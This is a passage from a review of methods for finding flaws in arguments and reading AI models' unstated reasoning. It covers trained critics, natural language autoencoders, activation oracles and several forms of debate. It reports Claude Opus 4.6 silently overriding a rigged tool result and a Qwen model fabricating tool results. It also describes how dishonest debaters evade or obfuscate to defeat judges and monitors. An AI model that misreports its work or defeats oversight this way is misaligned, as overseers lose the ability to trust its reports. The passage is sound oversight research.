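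Voting avoided that problem. The majority labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. But the vote compares only the labels. Suppose all 16 reports reject step 5, ten because of a sign error that isn't there and six because of a missing case, which is the real flaw. The label is right, but a report chosen at random to train the new verifier has a ten in sixteen chance of giving the wrong reason.

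The table shows how well the trained verifiers found the first faulty step in a solution or recognized that there was none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones and runs from 0 to 100.

| How the training data was made | Verifier that only labels steps | Verifier that also explains its labels |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check with the answer key | 66.4 | 63.2 |
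| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then self-review | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

In the self-review, the model criticized its own report and revised it. This made little difference to one verifier and slightly hurt the other. The review resembles meta-verification, but the model had not been trained on expert grades of such reports, which may be why the review helped so little.

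Verifiers that explained their labels were always less accurate than those that gave only labels. Yet when Rahman and colleagues used the verifiers to train a small model in mathematics, the model solved 47.4% of test problems after training with the verifier that gave explanations, compared with 44.1% after training with the one that gave only labels. Explanations can therefore be useful in training, but none of these scores measures whether the explanations are true.

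### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to look in a model's activations for information that it never writes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward this because, as models improve, more of their reasoning may not appear in their output, where people could check it. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

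One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested on several Claude models. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record the model's activation at one layer while it processes one word or part of a word.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description.
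3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.
4. The closer the reconstruction, the larger the verbalizer's reward. The reconstructor also trains to reduce the error.

The method needs no labeled examples of hidden thoughts, because nobody has to know what the activation means. But an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained both copies on these descriptions, which may have introduced biases that nobody has studied carefully.

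The main measure of success is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. If the activations' total squared distance from their average is 100 and the reconstructions' total squared error is 30, the share is 0.7. For the Claude versions, the share rose from 0.3–0.4 before the reconstruction training to 0.6–0.8.

The two copies could develop a private code, so the researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

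They also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects the model's behavior. In one setup, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction implied that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. But the effect depended on small details of the setup and did not appear in the public version of the model.

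### Accurate reconstruction, false description

A translation may let the reconstructor identify an activation even if it describes the activation wrongly, just as "the man drinking the martini" can pick out one guest at a party even if his glass contains water. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a basic weakness of the method, because its reward measures only identification.

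*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes, the classifiers described earlier, sorted the same activations into categories better than the system did.

The false statements are easy to find when they concern the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the translations of several neighboring words. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test was too noisy to show whether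 an individual claim was true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that false claims increased with the usual training. They changed the reward so that a description had to indicate the range of activations it could fit, not just its best guess. This limited the increase in false claims and kept the descriptions as useful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues for judging each claim in a translation separately. This is the right standard for finding flaws, because a translation that identifies a proof's topic but gets the faulty line wrong doesn't help a judge find the flaw.

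An activation oracle lets the researcher ask a question instead, such as whether the model has noticed an error. It learns from activations paired with questions whose answers are known. But a question can prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the questions shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also reports invented and vague answers, and its improvements to the training increased the oracles' abilities only slightly.

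They also point out that an oracle may recover the original text from the activations. An oracle that can reconstruct a proof might find the flaw by itself, even if the model under study never noticed it. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, so they may fail to report a concept that is present in the activations.

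Simpler tools leave less room for invented content. The Jacobian lens uses a single linear calculation at each layer to read individual concepts from an activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, and in preliminary tests this version was better at picking up intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning. A list of concepts can't state a flaw, but if a critic had silently worked out 27,760 while reading 27,860, a trace of the correct figure could show someone which line to check.

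### Errors noticed but not mentioned

The most relevant published case comes from an Anthropic audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. They did not mention deception or something being incorrect until the model wrote 491, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

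A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, confirmed that the model had calculated 491 in advance and that this answer outweighed the tool's result. It did not directly confirm that the model had noticed the conflict. The conflict is also easier to spot than a flaw in a proof, since anyone who could see the tool's output could compare the two numbers without a translation.

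*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a more systematic test. A Qwen model had to use a broken tool to look up facts or check the status of records. The researchers kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. They translated activations from the invented passage, and another model searched the translations for signs that Qwen had detected that the result was false, such as the phrase "mock license records". But the scores varied so much between training runs with different random seeds that the researchers did not use this test to compare translators. The test also can't show how often the same signs appear in truthful answers, because every case involved a fabrication.

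A model may have noticed something even if it doesn't show up in a translation. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but this suspicion appeared less often in the translations than in the model's replies. The researchers had translated only 50 randomly chosen words or parts of words from each long reply, but the suspicion was missing even from translations right next to where the model stated it.

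### Which flaws can each approach reach?

Training can reward a model for stating flaws, and it might also teach the model to search for flaws it can't yet locate. But training is limited by how well the checker can judge the critic's objections. CriticGPT learned mainly from bugs that contractors had invented and could explain, and DeepSeek's verifier was rewarded for flaws that another model accepted. A critic may get no more reward for a real flaw that the checker can't follow than for a made-up one, and it gets full reward for a false objection that convinces the checker.

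Translation doesn't depend on a checker in this way during training, so it could reveal a suspicion that no reward would have encouraged a model to state. But it can't locate a flaw that the model hasn't located. If a model rejects a proof only because the conclusion looks odd, an accurate translation will describe an odd conclusion. Translation may also fail when the model has no words for the flaw, since the verbalizer starts from ordinary English descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words.

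The researchers also consider it impractical to translate every token (a word or part of a word) of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each translation is about 500 tokens long. Someone checking a long proof would therefore have to choose which tokens to translate, which is difficult when they don't know where the flaw is.

Translations are probably safest when used as leads. If translations at several points near line 7 mention circular reasoning, a critic can examine line 7 and try to show where the circle is. The judge then checks the proof and not the translation, so a false lead wastes time but doesn't count as evidence against a correct proof. The judge must still be able to follow the critic's explanation. No published study appears to have tested translations as leads for a critic, or compared training with translation on the same flawed arguments.

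A flaw may also be hard to state in a single comment. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines of a program, which can be hard to find or explain. They suggested that one round of critique might be much weaker than a multi-step procedure such as debate.

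## How could several rounds of debate turn a suspicion into a stated flaw?

A critic who gets only one turn has to name the flaw outright, but a debater with several rounds can start from a suspicion. If she doubts a claim but can't say what is wrong with it, she can make her opponent support it with smaller claims. If the original claim is false, then either one of the smaller claims is false or they don't together imply the original. She disputes the part she thinks is wrong, and her opponent has to support that part with even smaller claims. They continue until the judge can check the disputed part directly. This is called recursion, because one disputed part becomes the whole subject of the next round.

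The debater can start without knowing where the flaw is, as long as she can recognize which part is false in each round. The checker used casting out nines to find the error in 347 × 286 in the same way, once she had the separate lines. In a debate, however, the opponent splits the argument into parts and has a strong incentive to hide the flaw while doing so.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with such a game. A human judge decides which of the two models gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. The proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

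"AI Safety via Debate" explains that a debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. If one debater recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other Bali, the first might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second might reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything about the two places. Debaters can also shorten an argument that has many steps in a row. One states what the first half establishes, and the other chooses which half to dispute.

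### Nine primes up to 20

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), a report on research at OpenAI, illustrates recursion with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, but there are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The table shows how the debate narrows the claim.

| Round | Disputed claim | True number | How the dishonest debater supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
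| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 8 | 5 up to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 4 | 3 up to 5, and 2 between 5 and 10 |
| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | 1 | The judge checks this claim |

The dishonest debater's counts for the parts have to add up to nine, but the true counts add up to eight, so at least one of the debater's counts must be too high. The dishonest debater can choose which part gets the extra prime, but can't remove it. By the third round, the judge only has to check that 7 is the only prime among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The honest debater, who at first said only that nine was too many, can now point to a flaw that anyone can check.

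With numbers this small, the honest debater could have just listed the eight primes. Irving and colleagues describe the same game for ranges too large for any judge to search. If the game is about the primes up to about a billion, halving the range 30 times leaves a single number. The judge only has to add up the two counts in each round and test whether the final number is prime.

The judge may be able to check the last step even if she doesn't know some of its terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake, the other replies that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. The judge may not know what a "left adjoint" or a "forgetful functor" is. But if both debaters agree that the object in question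 is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, that there is only one such functor, and that it has only one left adjoint, she can conclude that there is only one such object. The critic has already said where the *first* mistake is, so can't reject one of the agreed statements instead.

This could help a model that has found a flaw but can't describe it in words the judge would understand. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, and whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but isn't.

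### How often must the debater choose correctly?

Each halving doubles the length of the argument that a debate can handle. An argument of 1,024 steps takes ten halvings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and one of about a million steps takes 20. But each halving is also a chance to follow the wrong half. Suppose one step is faulty and the debater picks the half that contains it with probability *a* each time, independently of her other choices. Her chance of reaching the faulty step after *k* halvings is

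*a*ᵏ

| Chance of picking the faulty half | Reaches the flaw in 1,024 steps | Reaches the flaw in about a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

A debater who has a 90% chance of being right in each round finds the flaw among 1,024 steps about 350 times as often as one who guesses, but still misses it in almost two out of three debates.

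How accurate the honest debater must be depends on the purpose. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is the best strategy if the judge prefers it to any dishonest strategy more than half the time. If the honest debater loses whenever she misses the flaw, she must choose the correct half about 93% of the time to meet that standard over ten halvings. For their experiments, the researchers set a stricter target, requiring judges to identify the right answer in more than 90% of debates after reading for at most ten minutes. To meet that target over ten halvings, the honest debater would have to choose correctly about 99% of the time.

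The requirement could be lower. If an argument has several faulty steps, both halves may contain one, in which case either choice works. Dividing the argument into four parts instead of two would cut ten rounds to five, and a debater who was right 90% of the time would reach the flaw in 59% of debates. However, picking the faulty part out of four is harder than picking it out of two. The opponent also decides how to divide the argument and will try to make the faulty part look sound, so a debater may choose less accurately in a debate than when reviewing an ordinary argument.

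### Rules that came out of debates about physics

Barnes and colleagues tested debate with people, using short but tricky physics questions. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, if we ignore the weight of the air. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong one, and the judge was not an expert.

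At first, the debaters could write more or less what they liked, and the debates didn't work reliably, even when the judges were smart and motivated and spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and then added a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections a debater had answered. Both sides often just repeated the most convincing part of their case in slightly different words.

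To prevent evasion, the researchers introduced fixed rounds:

1. Both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters.
2. Both may object to the other's claims or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater either concedes an objection or contests it.
4. One contested objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. When no contested objections remain, or the debate reaches a set number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

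Changing the subject no longer helps much, because the judge decides the debate on one narrow claim. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater pick the objection in step 4, so a careless objection could make the honest debater lose the whole debate.

The judge also assumes that at least one debater never lies, so any claim both accept counts as true, and a debater clearly shown to have lied loses. Judging this way is easier than weighing two long arguments against each other. Barnes and colleagues don't expect the assumption always to be true. They worry that in training, a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give a model no reason to become slightly less dishonest.

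A later account by the same researchers, which BlueDot Narrated recorded, adds rules for the remaining problems. One was that a debater could mislead using only true claims. For example, a debater could argue that the water level must fall when floating ice melts, because ice shrinks as it melts and a smaller object takes up less room. Both claims are true, so an opponent who had to dispute one of them would lose. The conclusion is wrong because part of the ice was above the water. The researchers therefore added to every round the question of which answer is better given the claims. The honest debater can choose to debate that question instead of a particular claim.

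Another problem was looping. In one version, a random draw decided which debater chose the next topic, so a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time they won the draw. The debate might never reach anything the judge could check. Under the new rule, a debater has to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If neither is willing, the debate ends, and if both are, one of them is chosen at random. A debater who keeps stalling therefore loses more of their score the longer they do it.

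The researchers also needed a rule for probabilities, so they scored debaters by how much probability they had given to what turned out to be true. If the judge just picked whoever gave the better estimate once the truth was known, a dishonest debater who put a claim with a 98% chance of being true at 99.99% would win 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, compared with an honest estimate of 98%, and so loses on average.

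The rules also let a debater express a suspicion that she can't yet attach to one claim. She may be sure that claims A and B can't both be true, but not know which is false. If she gave each a 50% chance of being true, the judge might think there was a fair chance that both were. She can instead say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true. This accurately states what she knows, but she still has to choose which claim to pursue.

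### Making a debater commit to a meaning

Recursion made ambiguity a bigger problem, because each round takes a short claim out of its context. In the primes example, the dishonest debater claims that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater disputes the first count, the dishonest debater can list 2, 3 and 5. If she disputes the second, the list can be 5 and 7. Either answer sounds reasonable, but together they count 5 twice.

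**Cross-examination** prevents this by letting a debater question a separate copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. In the published example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". The copy replies that it means more than 5 and at most 10. That excludes 5, so the range contains only one prime, not the two claimed. If the copy had included 5, the range would have contained two primes, but the two counts would no longer have added up to five different primes, and the honest debater would have disputed the addition instead.

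The copy matters because it doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to, whereas the current opponent does and could choose whichever meaning helped it most.

A harder case came up in a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. To see why this is wrong, suppose 80 liters of ice and 10 liters of air are below the waterline, so the iceberg displaces 90 liters of water. When the air escapes, water fills the hollow and the ice sinks until 90 liters of it are below the waterline. The ice alone now displaces 90 liters instead of 80, but the total is still 90, so the tub doesn't overflow.

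The argument works only if "the iceberg" changes its meaning halfway through. When the honest debater asked why the displacement increased, the opponent could say that the word meant the ice. When she asked why the water would spill, it could mean the ice and the air together. She could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this took a lot of her limited space and didn't work reliably. With cross-examination, she asks an earlier copy which meaning it intended, and her next move depends on the reply:

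- If the copy says that it meant only the ice, she argues that the water needn't spill, because the total displacement may not have changed.
- If it says that it meant the ice and the air, she disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air doesn't sink but escapes.
- If it refuses to answer, she rephrases the question and, if necessary, shows the judge the evasive replies.

She can ask the same question of several copies that can't communicate with one another. If their answers conflict, she can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what she quotes.

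In a much simpler game, Irving and colleagues found that making the dishonest player commit to an answer in advance helped the honest player. The two players, both programs, saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a third program, the judge. The honest player won 74% of the games when the dishonest player could wait to see which wrong digit the judge might accept, and 89% when the dishonest player had to name a digit at the start.

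People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes. If an answer about an earlier statement is surprising, the debaters can return to that statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer the question. AI models are easy to copy, but training may be unstable, because a dishonest model would benefit from answers that its opponent can't easily predict but that match those of its own copies. The researchers thought the resulting game probably has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing.

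### What the theory guarantees

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program limited to a polynomial number of steps, which means that the limit grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

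Alone, this judge can solve only fairly easy problems. If one model supplies a witness, the judge can also handle problems whose answers are quick to check, a class called NP. If an opponent can then reply, it can handle puzzles like the earlier one with switches, where a single winning reply disproves a claim. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially with the size of the problem, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. A computer could solve these problems with a polynomial amount of memory, though it might take impractically long. One example is deciding who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The judge only has to watch two perfect players finish one game and count the score, without understanding their strategy.

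Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this to **NEXP**, which includes all of PSPACE and probably much more. For problems in NEXP, even the proof of an answer may be exponentially long, so no debater could write it out for the judge. Cross-examination helps for the same reason as in the iceberg debate. To divide a long computation in half, a debater has to describe the computer's memory at the midpoint. If the memory is too large to fit in the transcript, the description will be vague, and a dishonest debater can interpret it differently depending on which half is in dispute. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask copies of the debater for one small piece of the memory at a time, and those copies haven't been told which half is in dispute.

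The judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the debate and the original question a judge has to inspect. In their method, one debater writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which operation it is, then checks its result against its two inputs. For a computation with *m* operations, this takes at most

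log₂ *m* + 3

bits. That is 13 bits for 1,024 operations, 23 for about a million and 43 for about a trillion. The researchers prove that every problem in PSPACE needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, and they put the figure at around 20 for a question of a million bits.

Picking one operation out of a million in a single move saves the judge's time but is harder for the critic. Repeated halving would take 20 rounds, but in each round the critic would only have to choose between two parts. These smaller choices are the main appeal of several rounds for a debater who starts with only a suspicion.

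These theorems all assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge follows the rules without error. In the earlier table, this corresponds to a debater who picks the faulty half 100% of the time. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one may build an argument whose faulty step neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different procedure meant to solve this problem.

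### Arguments that don't divide neatly

Recursion also requires every false argument to have a false part, and some don't. If someone claims that a fair coin landed heads 100 times in a row, each toss is believable but the whole claim isn't. Irving and colleagues describe the same problem for simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

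A similar difficulty arises when a judgment rests on many weak pieces of evidence, as a model's suspicion may well do. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarize the evidence and state how strong each piece is, so the opponent can attack any piece the debater has overstated. Their approach works if the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general.

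In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes a form of debate that doesn't require factored cognition, which means answering a question by breaking it into smaller ones. He assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation of why it is bad. A defeater may itself be misleading, but then it has a defeater too.

In the example, someone who has found $100 asks two AI systems what to do with it. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second concedes. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one. If it does, the system that made it gains one point and the other loses two.

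The penalty is larger than the reward so that debaters are discouraged from telling convincing lies. Suppose a losing debater considers a false rebuttal that would persuade the judge. It earns one point immediately, but the opponent will refute it unless the debate ends first, which happens with probability *p*. If the penalty for a defeat were one point, the lie would earn an average of 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* points, so the debater would always gain by lying. With a penalty of two points, the average is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so lying loses points on average when the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

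In the comments, Rohin Shah pointed out that the same penalty could lead an honest debater to concede. She gains a point for exposing a lie but loses two if her opponent then persuades the judge with another lie, so she does better by conceding if her opponent is more likely than not to succeed. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem and later added a note that the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring to ordinary zero-sum scoring.

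Demski also claims less for this version of debate than Irving and colleagues do for theirs. The judge assesses each statement on its merits, without assuming that one debater is honest, and the extra rounds correct the judge's mistakes. Demski therefore argues only that this version can handle problems in NP. It may suit practical advice, where there is often no obvious way to divide an argument in half. But it is less help to a debater who only suspects a flaw, because she has to explain what is wrong in a single turn, as an ordinary critic does.

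## What happens when neither debater can find the faulty step?

Recursion works only if the honest debater can tell, in each round, which part of the argument is false. Sometimes she is sure that a conclusion is wrong but doesn't know which of the claims behind it to dispute, and her opponent may not know either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It is the hardest case of detecting a flaw without locating it, because the debater can't state the flaw even though she has every reason to.

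An honest debater may say that some step in a flawed argument must be wrong without being able to say which. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

### The factors of RSA-2048

In the account BlueDot Narrated recorded, Barnes and colleagues use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

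The honest debater can show that a number isn't prime without knowing its factors. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime. The factors of 91 are 7 and 13, but the calculation doesn't use them. More refined tests do the same for numbers with hundreds of digits.

The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater picks some number X in that range and makes two claims:

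- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor between X and its square root.

One of these claims is false, because one of the two primes lies in that range. But if the honest debater could say which claim is false, she would know which side of X the prime is on. She could then repeat this with a new X, and about 1,024 correct choices would give her the factor. Choosing the right half every time is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

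The honest debater can say only that one of the claims is wrong and that she doesn't know which. Her opponent can answer that her own proof that the test works also contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, every step of the honest one will be correct, but so will almost every step of the dishonest one, since nearly all ranges of numbers don't contain the factor. A judge able to check every step wouldn't need a debate. Both debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

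The researchers don't think this example would make a real debate fail. The honest debater could point out that finding a mistake in a primality proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. Her opponent's failure to find a mistake is therefore evidence that the proof is sound, while her own failure to find the factor means little. She can make this reply only because the two arguments look so different.

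The example also depends on factoring being hard. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number from the same series, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used a known method, and the computation it needs rises so steeply with the size of the number that the result doesn't extend to 2,048 bits. As of December 5, no government, company or research team had announced breaking RSA-2048, according to 路老闆's review of the official statements, *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (2026).

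Factoring may not stay hard. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report about what the companies told the US National Security Agency. If factoring became easy, the honest debater could name a factor, which would be a perfect witness. Researchers would need another example, but the problem would remain for any search that is too hard for both debaters.

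### What happened in the physics debates

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that finding the best move in a debate might take too much computation. Barnes and colleagues added that people could exploit this difficulty in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Their published examples concern an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, the early divisions of the argument don't reveal which half contains the mistake, and finding it seems to require checking every claim.

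The researchers looked for a way to recognize these arguments. One possibility was that a dishonest argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached the conclusion. But an honest debater may also have reached hers through intuition or a shortcut, and then has to construct a longer argument that the judge can follow.

Honest arguments, like dishonest ones, were long and depended on many separate claims, so this did not distinguish the two. The researchers wrote out less than half of two honest arguments and already had around 30 claims for each, and a single error could have undermined the whole argument. The debaters' probabilities for individual claims differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers considered unreasonable to expect.

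These are worked examples, so they don't show how often the tactic would succeed. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters already had easier ways to confuse a judge, such as ambiguity.

### Which arguments can a judge still trust?

The earlier theorems assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let them factor RSA-2048. Real debaters can't do this, and a debate between them can establish much less. Barnes and colleagues conclude that if the honest debater is limited to a polynomial number of steps, the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA. These answers have a proof short enough to write down and quick enough to check, with a small chance of error. Debate had seemed to reach PSPACE and NEXP, which are probably much larger classes.

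In practice, they would trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw, perhaps because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least 10% of the steps are faulty. If it does fail, about 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a faulty step. If a single faulty step can ruin the conclusion, the judge has to check 95% of the steps for the same assurance, as with the conference schedule described earlier. Debate might still let people verify arguments too long to read unaided, but these arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model.

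The researchers believe that many important decisions can't be justified this way. An expert may rightly be 90% confident in an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over years. Translating those reasons into steps that a layperson can check may produce an argument so long and unfamiliar that even the expert couldn't find an error in it. A model that detects flaws through its own concepts would have the same problem.

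### Writing out every step

One solution is to forbid arguments too long to write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes adapting the method described earlier for computations to arguments that rest on human judgment. One debater writes out the whole argument in enough detail that a person with plenty of time could check all of it. The opponent names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step.

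An honest opponent can find a faulty step by working through the text, which takes about as much computation as producing it. The researchers call the method doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. They prove that the honest debater always wins when human judgments are consistent, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also prove that the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

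This defeats the dishonest argument about RSA-2048. To show by search that the number has no smaller factors, a debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor up to a 309-digit number, which is impossible. The honest debater's primality test and its proof are short enough to write down.

Human judgments vary, so a second version of the method uses probabilities. In the researchers' example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. The model must also estimate how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the opponent disputes this estimate, several people judge the study, and the model wins if about 75% of them agree.

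Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument, so the guarantee requires that the conclusion not depend too much on them. If no judgment's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K*ε, where *K* is a fixed number. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For an argument of a million steps, *K* must be well below 1,000.

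The number of human judgments required doesn't grow, but it can still be large. Even if *K* is 1, the constants in the published procedure require about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step. The version of the theorem that the researchers checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, uses different constants.

The main drawback of this method is that it gives up much of what made recursion attractive. It can't handle a conclusion whose full justification is too long to write, even if both debaters know the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether some other procedure could handle such conclusions without allowing obfuscated arguments again.

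### Giving probabilities instead of choosing a step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which its authors revised in July 2026, returns to recursion but no longer requires the doubter to choose where the flaw is. One model, Alice, answers the question and defends her answer. The other, Bob, only estimates probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates how likely the claim under debate is to be true.
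2. Alice divides the claim into smaller ones, and says whether Bob's estimate was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, which becomes the subject of the next round.
5. After the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

Alice earns points when Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous estimate in the direction she predicted. In the last round, she earns them if his estimate differs from the human judgment in that direction. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong. So Alice now has to locate an error in Bob's estimates.

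Suppose she divides a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. Bob can say just that. He gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true and says that they can't all be. Alice might pick one and say that 90% is too low. If a person then judges it, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. Her average gain is

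0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She could do better only by knowing which claim is false.

The same happens with RSA-2048. Bob runs the primality test and says that exactly one of the two claims about X is false, assigning each a 50% chance if he has no better information. Alice could exploit this only if she knew which side of X the factor is on. The rules from the physics debates also let a debater express such a doubt, but unlike Bob, she still had to choose which claim to pursue.

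*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this situation to code review. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often still estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to make the code credible, even if the reviewer doubts each test.

### Why the argument has to be stable

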